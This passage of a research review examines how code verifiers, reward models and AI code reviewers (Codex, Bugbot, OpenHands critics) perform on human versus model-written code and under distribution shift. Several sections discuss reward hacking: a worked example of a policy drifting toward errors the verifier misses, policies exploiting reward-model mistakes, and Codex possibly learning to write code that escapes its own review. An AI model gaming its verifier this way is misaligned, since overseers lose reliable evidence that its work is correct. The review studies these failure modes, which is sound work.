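| Correct verdicts only | 32.3% | 52.7% | 67.2% |
| Short reasoning | 35.4% | 50.1% | 54.3% |

Removing on-policy training lowered the smallest verifier's score by 23 points and the largest's by 7. The smallest verifier's resulting score of 21.1% is worse than random guessing. It often failed to answer in the required form, so some of the 23-point drop reflects formatting rather than skill at judging code. Before any training, this model answered only about 1% of questions correctly, so useful verdicts were very unlike what it would have written. Off-policy training tends to work badly in such cases.

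Removing long reasoning lowered the largest verifier's score by 26 points, more than removing any other part of the method did. Most of that loss came from a tighter length limit, since the short-reasoning verifier could write only 4,096 tokens, compared with 16,384 for the full method. A 14B verifier trained to reason at length but limited to 4,096 tokens scored 62.7%, only 8 points more than the short-reasoning one. Learning from incorrect verdicts as well as correct ones added 12 or 13 points at every size.

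The benefit of on-policy training also depended on the type of shift. It raised the 14B verifier's score by 13 points on misleading edits and 9 points on programs written by stronger models, but it didn't help on subtler errors, where the on-policy verifier scored 66.8% and the off-policy one 67.6%. On-policy training cost about $37 per step, five times as much as the off-policy method.

To test whether these results carried over to practical use, the researchers had 21 verifiers choose among 16 solutions that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote for each of 1,055 other contest problems. Random choice would have solved 15.6% of the problems and perfect choice 26.2%. The verifiers' choices solved between 16.6% and 24.8%, so the best verifier achieved about 87% of the possible gain over random choice. The researchers consider training a policy with a verifier the best way to test it, but they did not do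 so because it was too expensive for so many comparisons.

### Recognising hard problems

In *Aletheia*, the verifier compared solutions to the same problem. Many other studies score each program separately and then pool the results, which can hide a weakness at such comparisons. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, measured performance both ways. They varied the benchmark or the programming language but kept the source of the code fixed by having Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b each judge their own programs.

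Two of their predictors work without running the program. One is the model's confidence, the probability it gives to "Yes" when asked whether the program is correct. The other is a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations from just before it answers.

They measured the predictors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen correct program scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows the results for predicting whether a program passes its tests. LiveCodeBench contains contest problems, and BigCodeBench contains practical tasks that use software libraries.

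| Training and test data | Qwen, probe | Qwen, confidence | gpt-oss, probe | gpt-oss, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same language | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| New language | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| BigCodeBench for both | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| LiveCodeBench, then BigCodeBench | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 |

The probes' scores fell by 0.09 and 0.17 on a new language, while confidence hardly changed. Qwen's probe trained on LiveCodeBench scored 0.84 there and 0.66 on BigCodeBench. Most of that drop reflects a harder benchmark, since a probe trained on BigCodeBench itself reached only 0.69 there. But the probe trained on BigCodeBench scored 0.70 on LiveCodeBench, well below the 0.84 of the probe trained there.

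A predictor can get a high AUROC even if it can't tell correct from incorrect solutions to the same problem. Suppose a model solves an easy problem in nine of ten attempts and a hard one in one of ten. A predictor gives every solution to the easy problem a score of 0.9 and every solution to the hard one 0.1. Its AUROC over all 20 programs is 0.90, because most of the correct programs are solutions to the easy problem. Within each problem its AUROC is 0.5, so it can't help choose between two solutions to the same problem.

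The real predictors had a similar weakness. In a new language, their AUROC was 0.67 to 0.81 over all programs, but only 0.58 to 0.64 among programs for the same problem. Campos and colleagues also trained a probe on Qwen's activations from before the model had written any code. In the same language, this probe scored 0.891, compared with 0.886 for the probe that used the finished program. For Qwen, the probe had evidently learned mostly which problems the model tends to fail.

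The probe for gpt-oss learned something about the code. Among programs for the same problem, it scored 0.77 in the language it was trained on but only 0.61 in a new one, so its ability to recognise incorrect programs depended largely on the training language.

This matters when training a policy with GRPO, which learns only from differences between attempts at the same problem. The imaginary predictor with an AUROC of 0.90 would therefore provide no training signal.

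Campos and colleagues also tried to predict whether a model's yes-or-no verdict on its own program was right, but these predictors transferred worse. For Qwen, those trained on LiveCodeBench scored between 0.45 and 0.49 on BigCodeBench, no better than guessing. The researchers then searched for a small part of the model's activations that controls its verdict, by copying that part from one program's run into another's and checking that the answer changed to match. For Qwen, a probe restricted to this part scored 0.73 in a new language, compared with 0.67 for the ordinary probe. It also did better when trained on BigCodeBench and tested on LiveCodeBench, scoring 0.70 compared with 0.52. For gpt-oss, the restricted probe had no advantage in a new language.

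### Whose attempts should a reward model learn from?

A reward model can estimate the probability that an agent's patch to a software project is correct from the full record of the attempt, including the commands the agent ran. The training labels come from running the project's tests. Two studies varied which agents produced the attempts.

Pan and colleagues trained verifiers on attempts by their own fine-tuned agent (on-policy), on attempts by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (off-policy), or on both. Each verifier then chose from up to eight attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task. With only off-policy training, the success rate levelled off at about 22%, barely above the agent's 20.6% for a single attempt. Training on both kinds raised it to 27%, and on-policy attempts alone gave a moderate gain. The mixed set may have helped partly because it was larger, since the researchers had 875 successful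 on-policy attempts and 443 off-policy ones.

*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) found much smaller differences. It tested reward models on two agents, Qwen3-Coder-Flash and the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max, and used Claude Sonnet 4 for the off-policy attempts. The table shows the AUROC and the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved when the reward model chose from 32 attempts.

| Training attempts | Flash, AUROC | Flash, solved | Max, AUROC | Max, solved |
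|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tested agent's own | 0.785 | 58.6% | 0.727 | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4's | 0.778 | 58.2% | 0.728 | 70.6% |
| Both | 0.804 | 59.6% | 0.751 | 70.2% |

Replacing an agent's own attempts with Claude's reduced the number of solved tasks by two out of 500 for both agents. Mixing the two sets of attempts raised the AUROC for both agents but gave Max its lowest share of solved tasks. Each AUROC was calculated over attempts at all 500 tasks together, so it may partly measure how well the reward model separates hard tasks from easy ones.

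The two studies' results may differ because Shum and colleagues used much more data. They found that reward models trained on fewer than 5,000 attempts could do worse when given more attempts to choose from. A larger set is more likely to include an unusual wrong attempt that gets a very high score. Claude Sonnet 4 may also be closer to the Qwen3-Coder agents in how it works than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were to the much weaker agent in the earlier study.

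The finished reward model, trained on attempts by Qwen3-Coder and Claude, also judged attempts by a third agent, OpenHands-LM-32B. Its AUROC was 0.748 on those attempts, compared with 0.783 on Flash's and 0.768 on Max's. Two older reward models from other projects also scored lowest on OpenHands-LM, so its attempts were probably just harder to judge.

### Using a reward model to train a policy

Choosing the best of several attempts depends only on which one scores highest, while reinforcement learning uses every score. Shum and colleagues compared two early reward models that improved results by similar amounts, 4.7 and 4.5 points, when used to choose among attempts. When they used each to train a policy, the policy improved steadily with one, but training collapsed with the other.

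The reward model that failed had an AUROC 0.095 lower than the other model's. It was also worse calibrated, with an average gap between its scores and the true success rates that was three times as large. If a model is well calibrated, then, for example, 90% of the attempts it scores at 0.9 are correct.

They then trained a 30-billion-parameter policy with four kinds of reward and tested it on several benchmarks.

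| Reward | SWE-bench Live | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and reward model | 22.4% | 35.7% | 32.5% |
| Reward model only | 20.4% | 33.0% | 31.3% |
| Tests only | 20.0% | 33.3% | 30.0% |
| Badly calibrated reward model | 12.0% | 21.0% | 15.0% |

The combined reward also did best on SWE-bench Verified, with 54.8% compared with 51.8% for tests alone. An attempt earns 1 if it passes the tests, 0 if it fails them and −0.5 if it is unfinished, plus the reward model's score, which is between 0 and 1. A failing attempt can therefore never earn more than a passing one, which limits what the policy can gain by exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

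With the reward model alone, the policy improved quickly at first but less in the later stages. Shum and colleagues think errors in the reward model's scores are the likely cause. The reward model may have been too inaccurate from the start to improve the policy further, or the policy may have moved towards attempts that the reward model scores inaccurately. Comparing the reward model's accuracy on attempts from the beginning and end of training would help to separate these explanations.

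### A policy that keeps training

Across these experiments, verifiers usually lost little performance when only the author of the code changed. They lost more when the errors were subtler or the programming language was new, and no method of predicting whether a model's verdicts were right transferred reliably between benchmarks. Models wrote almost all of the code that the verifiers judged, so the experiments don't show how much performance a verifier loses when it moves from human code to a model's.

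These studies also do not show whether a verifier stays accurate when a policy trains against it for a long time. The misleading edits in *Aletheia* were the same for every verifier, whereas a policy in training can find the weaknesses of the verifier that rewards it. The training runs in *SWE-RM* come closest, but the paper compares their final scores and does not track the reward model's accuracy as the policy changes. Kirchner and colleagues did train sneaky provers against a fixed verifier for thousands of steps, in games based on grade-school mathematics.

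A simple calculation shows why testing a verifier before training may not predict the result. Suppose half of a policy's programs are correct, 49% have ordinary errors and 1% have a rare error that the verifier always misses. The verifier accepts 80% of the correct programs and 10% of those with ordinary errors. In each round, the policy learns to imitate the accepted programs, so each kind's share grows or shrinks depending on how often the verifier accepts it.

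| Rounds of training | Correct | Ordinary errors | Rare error | Accepted by the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 49% | 1% | 46% |
| 3 | 96% | 0.2% | 4% | 81% |
| 10 | 84% | almost 0% | 16% | 83% |
| 20 | 37% | almost 0% | 63% | 93% |

The acceptance rate keeps rising, but after 20 rounds the policy writes fewer correct programs than at the start. Before training, this verifier would have rejected 88% of the policy's wrong programs, and a sample of 100 wrong programs would have included only about two with the rare error.

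## Code reviewers in use on human and model code

The verifiers in the last section judged almost only model-written code. Automatic reviewers in everyday use comment on pull requests from both people and models, so their results allow a direct comparison of the two kinds of code. The companies that run these reviewers usually count how often developers change the code in response to comments, and no test suite checks whether the comments are right.

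### The Codex reviewer

Codex is OpenAI's coding agent. Trębacz and colleagues trained the same model to review code, building on earlier work such as CriticGPT. The reviewer can search the whole project and run its code. By October 2025, it was reviewing more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI, as well as OpenAI's own.

The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely by itself. OpenAI did not publish the equivalent figure for human-written pull requests. Authors changed the code after 46% of the comments on Codex's pull requests, compared with 53% of the comments on human-written ones.

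The author's response is useful as a label because the author usually knows what the code is for. In a talk about the project, Trębacz said that even very experienced engineers hired by OpenAI found it hard to judge comments on code they didn't maintain. But authors can also misjudge comments, and more than once she thought a comment on her own code was wrong and discovered only after an hour's work that it was right. A busier developer might have ignored such a comment, and the label would then have counted against a valid warning.

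The seven-point gap could therefore arise because developers act on a smaller share of the valid comments on Codex's code, or because a smaller share of the comments on that code are valid. Suppose that developers act only on valid comments. If 60% of the comments on both kinds of code are valid, developers act on 88% of the valid ones for human code and 77% for Codex's. If developers act on 90% of valid comments in both cases, about 59% of the comments on human code are valid and 51% of those on Codex's. The published figures fit both explanations, but only the second implies that the reviewer is less accurate on Codex's code.

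People may respond differently to review comments on code a model wrote than to comments on their own code. Someone who has put little work into a pull request may abandon it instead of fixing it. ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa* reports data from LinearB, which measures developers' productivity. In the best-performing organisations, developers merged 79% of agents' pull requests within 30 days, compared with 92% of people's. One problem was that an agent's change often has no clear owner. On the other hand, asking Codex to fix its own code takes little effort, which should make people more willing to act on a comment.

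### Finding known issues again

Response rates cover only the comments a reviewer makes, not the bugs it misses. To measure recall, Trębacz and colleagues collected issues that an earlier reviewer had found in OpenAI's code and that people had confirmed. They then counted how many of these issues GPT-5.1-Codex found with different limits on how much it could think.

The reviewer found a large share of the serious issues even when it used a small fraction of the tokens spent on writing the code. At every token budget, it caught a larger share of the serious issues in human-written code than of those in Codex's code, and its recall fell faster on Codex's code as the budget shrank. Trębacz and colleagues suggest that Codex's code may be harder to verify.

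They also judge that the reviewer "remains similarly effective" on both kinds of code. They base this on a different measure, how often the reviewer raises issues that developers act on. Suppose human code and Codex code each contain 100 serious issues. The reviewer finds 70 of the human ones and 60 of Codex's, and raises 60 false alarms on each. If developers act on every valid comment and ignore the false alarms, they act on 54% of the comments on human code and 50% of those on Codex's. These rates are similar, although the reviewer misses 40 of Codex's issues and only 30 of the human ones. The gap in recall may also be small at the budgets OpenAI normally uses, since it grew as the budget shrank.

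One possible cause is that the same model writes and reviews the code. Codex may miss an error in review that it missed while writing, unless it thinks for longer. But people and Codex probably work on different tasks, and the issues in Codex's code may be subtler. Testing a reviewer based on an unrelated model on the same issues would help separate these explanations. If it also found fewer of the issues in Codex's code, the likely cause would be the issues rather than the shared model.

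The choice of test issues may also hide part of the gap. The test leaves out any bug that the earlier reviewer missed, much as the CriticGPT study left out bugs that its human raters missed. If the earlier reviewer missed more of the subtle bugs in Codex's code, the true difference in recall is larger than the measured one. The test also can't count new findings as correct, because nobody has checked them.

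Because the reviewer and the writer are the same model, Codex might also learn to write code that escapes its own review. Comment counts show no obvious sign of leniency. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) found that the Codex reviewer left an average of 0.89 comments on Codex's pull requests and 0.91 on other agents'. The reviewers built into Copilot, Devin and Amazon Q left 58% to 65% more comments on their own product's pull requests. However, the study did not adjust for the size of the changes or check whether the comments were right.

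### When a comment is worth making

Trębacz and colleagues argue that the verifier used in training and the reviewer given to people need different designs. A person has to read and check every comment, so a reviewer that raises too many false alarms will lose its users. They propose that the reviewer should choose comments that maximise

p × S − V − (1 − p) × F,

where p is the probability that the comment is correct, S is the cost that a correct comment saves, V is the cost of checking it and F is the harm done by a false alarm. Making the comment is worthwhile when this is above zero, which means

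p > (V + F) / (S + F).

Suppose that checking a comment takes 10 minutes and a false alarm does additional harm equivalent to losing 20 minutes. For a bug that would waste two hours later, the reviewer should comment if the estimated probability that the bug is real is above 21%. For a problem that would waste 12 minutes, the probability needs to be 94%. A typo that would waste five minutes doesn't justify a comment even at 100%, because checking the comment takes longer than that.

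In training, no person reads the verdicts, so V is close to zero. With V at zero and F at five minutes, the threshold for the two-hour bug falls to 4%. Trębacz and colleagues accept more false alarms during training to catch as many mistakes as possible. The training verifier can also use extra information about the task, while the deployed reviewer often has to infer what the developer wanted. Trębacz and colleagues warn that if one verifier did both jobs, the policy might learn an overcautious or artificial style that scores well with the verifier but annoys users.

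This argument is weak because it assumes that false alarms do little harm in training. A false alarm in training is a false negative, meaning correct code marked as wrong, and false negatives in SWE-Gym led to rewards for doing more than the user had asked. An over-sensitive verifier is therefore safest when its false alarms don't consistently favour one kind of program over another.

### A changed line as a training label

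The software company Atlassian uses developers' responses to train a filter for its own code reviewer. The filter, called the comment ranker, predicts whether a developer will change the line a comment refers to. Its training labels come from more than 53,000 comments on Atlassian's projects.

The ranker was sensitive to a change of project. When Atlassian extended the reviewer from a few projects to all of them, the share of comments followed by a code change fell from about 40% to 33%. It returned to about 40% after Atlassian retrained the ranker on comments from the added projects. Switching the model that wrote the comments from GPT-4o to Claude 3.5 Sonnet had little effect. About 45% of human reviewers' comments are followed by a code change.

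The ranker takes only the comment as input, so it can't verify the code or check whether the comment is true. It has learned which comments developers tend to act on, which is useful for deciding what to show them.

A changed line also doesn't prove that anyone fixed the problem. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, describes a function that should accept only positive quantities but accepts −3. A developer reformats the line, so the review comment counts as resolved even though the function still accepts −3. A later change makes the function reject negative numbers but not zero. Another makes it reject both, but then an edit to a different function lets zero through again.

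Alenezi tested the changed-line rule on 441 problems in artificial project histories. The rule counted the problem as resolved in 72.9% of the cases where it was still there. Alenezi built these histories to include partial repairs and relapses, so the figure doesn't show how often the rule fails in real projects.

Other companies have a model compare the comments with the final code. Cursor's *Building a better Bugbot* describes a model that checks which of the issues reported by Bugbot, Cursor's reviewer, have been fixed when a pull request is merged. Cursor's *Changelog* put the share fixed at 78% in April 2026. This doesn't show that Bugbot is more accurate than the Codex reviewer, because OpenAI counts code changes after a comment and the two companies have different users. Cursor has since let Bugbot turn developers' responses into rules for later reviews. If a project's developers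 habitually ignore some kind of valid warning, Bugbot could learn to stop giving it.

The agent company OpenHands also uses a model as judge. In *The Verification Stack*, Wang and Smith (2026) define the precision of the company's review bot as the share of its suggestions that reach the merged code, but they count a pull request with no suggestions as 100% precise. A bot that made no suggestions on 40 of 100 pull requests, and had half of its suggestions accepted on each of the others, would score 70%. They define recall as the bot's share of all accepted suggestions, so a bug that nobody noticed doesn't lower it.

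*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 383 code suggestions by AI reviewers that developers had answered but not adopted. The suggestion was incorrect in 28.7% of cases. In another 24.0%, the developer fixed the problem in a different way, and in 11.2% the developer claimed to have fixed it but the researchers found no matching change. So in about a third of cases, the developer seems to have agreed that there was a problem, which a label based on adopting the exact suggestion would have missed.

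### Training on merged and surviving code

A label can also come from what later happens to the code. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a critic for OpenHands' coding agent on records of real use. The critic takes as input the agent's work on one user request, which they call a segment, and predicts whether it will succeed.

They tried two outcomes as labels: whether the pull request containing the agent's code was merged, and code survival, which is the share of lines from a segment's commits that remain in the final merged change. If the agent wrote 40 lines and 30 remain, survival is 0.75. Survival is calculated separately for each segment, while the merge label is the same for every segment in a pull request, including those whose code the user threw away.

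Only 9,750 of the 151,837 segments (6%) had a merge label and 5,349 (4%) had a survival label, because the researchers often could not trace a commit to the segment that produced it. To use the rest, they had OpenAI's o3 model mark 24 kinds of behaviour in every segment, such as misunderstanding the request or testing too little. The critic learned to predict these marks together with the outcome.

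The table compares the AUROC of differently trained critics on new segments from real use. Each production-trained critic was tested on the outcome it was trained to predict.

| Training | Merge | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym attempts only | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| With production outcomes | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| With production outcomes and behaviours | 0.58 | 0.69 |

The critic trained only on SWE-Gym did no better than guessing. OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) presents this as a reason to train on production data. Some of the failure must come from the labels, since passing tests is not the same as surviving to the merge. But the critic also seems to have been weak in general. On SWE-bench tasks with both successful and failed attempts, it picked a successful attempt out of eight 45.6% of the time, compared with 57.9% for a random choice. It learned from only 4,238 attempts,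 which may have been too few, as with Shum and colleagues' smaller training sets.

OpenHands also argues that survival is a better label than merging, because its critics scored 0.69 when predicting survival and 0.58 when predicting merging. But these scores are for different outcomes, and without the behaviour marks they were almost equal. The 0.69 also depends on counting a segment as successful only if all of its code survived. When half was enough, the score was 0.54. With 1,083 test segments, chance alone could move a score by about 0.03 either way, and probably by more because segments from one conversation tend to share an outcome.

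Comparing the behaviours suggests how different production labels are from test results. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, when o3 had marked a behaviour.

| Behaviour | Production | SWE-bench | SWE-Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left the work incomplete | +1 | −21 | −21 |
| Tested too little | −1 | −21 | −14 |
| Misunderstood the request | −5 | −25 | −16 |
| Repeated a failed action | +6 | −20 | −19 |

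In real use, a user can ask for the missing part in the next message, so incomplete work may still end up in the merged code. That could explain the first row. Repeating a failed action seems less likely to help, so the six-point increase probably reflects something else, such as the kind of task or how determined the user was to finish it.

Survival labels did contain useful information. Fine-tuning a 30-billion-parameter model on 3,673 segments whose code had all survived raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 46.6% to 50.4%. Fine-tuning on the same number of random segments gave 46.2%. Segments chosen by the critic gave 47.8%, which is only six more tasks than the model solved without fine-tuning.

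The production-trained critic could also choose among attempts at benchmark tasks. It chose correctly among eight attempts 73.8% of the time, compared with 45.6% for the benchmark critic on the same tasks, although the production-trained critic's training set included the same SWE-Gym attempts. The behaviour marks made its performance less dependent on which model had written the code. A critic trained on survival without the marks beat random choice among four attempts by 7.0 points on Claude Sonnet 4.5's code, but did 8.1 points worse than random choice on Claude Opus 4.5's. With the marks, the critic beat random choice by 3.9 and 2.6 points respectively.

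Neither outcome shows that code is correct. A merge may reflect the judgment of one person, who often also worked on the code. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) reports a study by Raida and Hou in which a single developer reviewed and fixed the code in 78.9% of 25,264 agent pull requests. Code can survive until the merge because nobody noticed a bug, and survival after the merge is also hard to interpret. Rahman and colleagues cite a study in which developers mostly changed AI-generated files to extend features and human-written files to fix bugs. If survival were measured over months, a deleted line would therefore be weaker evidence of a bug in AI-generated code than in human code.

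### Reviews of human and agent pull requests

Zhong and colleagues' full dataset covers 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects. They counted a review comment as successful if a related change stayed in the merged code. The table gives the share of conversations that ended this way after the reviewer's first round of comments.

| Reviewer | Author of the code | Conversations | Ended with a change after the first round |
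|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 116,874 | 47.6% |
| Human | Agent | 6,519 | 17.5% |
| AI | Human | 154,469 | 24.5% |
| AI | Agent | 928 | 30.9% |

The 17.5% figure may greatly understate how effective human reviews of agent code are. Two thirds of the conversations about agent code continued past the first round, usually because the agent replied, whereas almost none of those about human code did. Of the conversations that ended after the first round, about 52% of those about agent code and 48% of those about human code led to a change. Changes were less common in later rounds, so the overall rate may still be lower for agent code than for human code.

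AI reviewers' comments led to changes more often on agent code than on human code, the opposite of what OpenAI found for Codex. But the 928 conversations are a small sample, and in 94% of them an agent was reviewing its own code. Some of these agents may have carried out their own suggestions without anyone deciding whether those suggestions were right.

Who reviews the code also depends on who wrote it. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, compared reviewed pull requests within the same projects. Humans were the only reviewers on 8.1% of the agents' pull requests, compared with 25.2% of people's. About 26% of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a failing check, compared with 2% of those on people's. Treating every human comment as a report of a problem would therefore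 mislabel more agent code than human code.

Counting the problems a reviewer reports isn't a reliable way to compare human and model code either. Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts* (2025) describes data from CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer. The reviewer reported an average of 10.83 issues per AI-assisted pull request and 6.45 per human one. The AI-assisted code may have contained more bugs, but larger changes or more false alarms could also produce this difference.

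Human reviewers are commenting less on code in open-source AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that by June 2026, the number of human comments per thousand changed lines had fallen to 36% of the early 2024 level for pull requests that used AI and 46% for the others. If reviewers are also finding fewer bugs, a test set made from issues that people have confirmed will cover a shrinking share of the bugs in new code, especially code written with AI.
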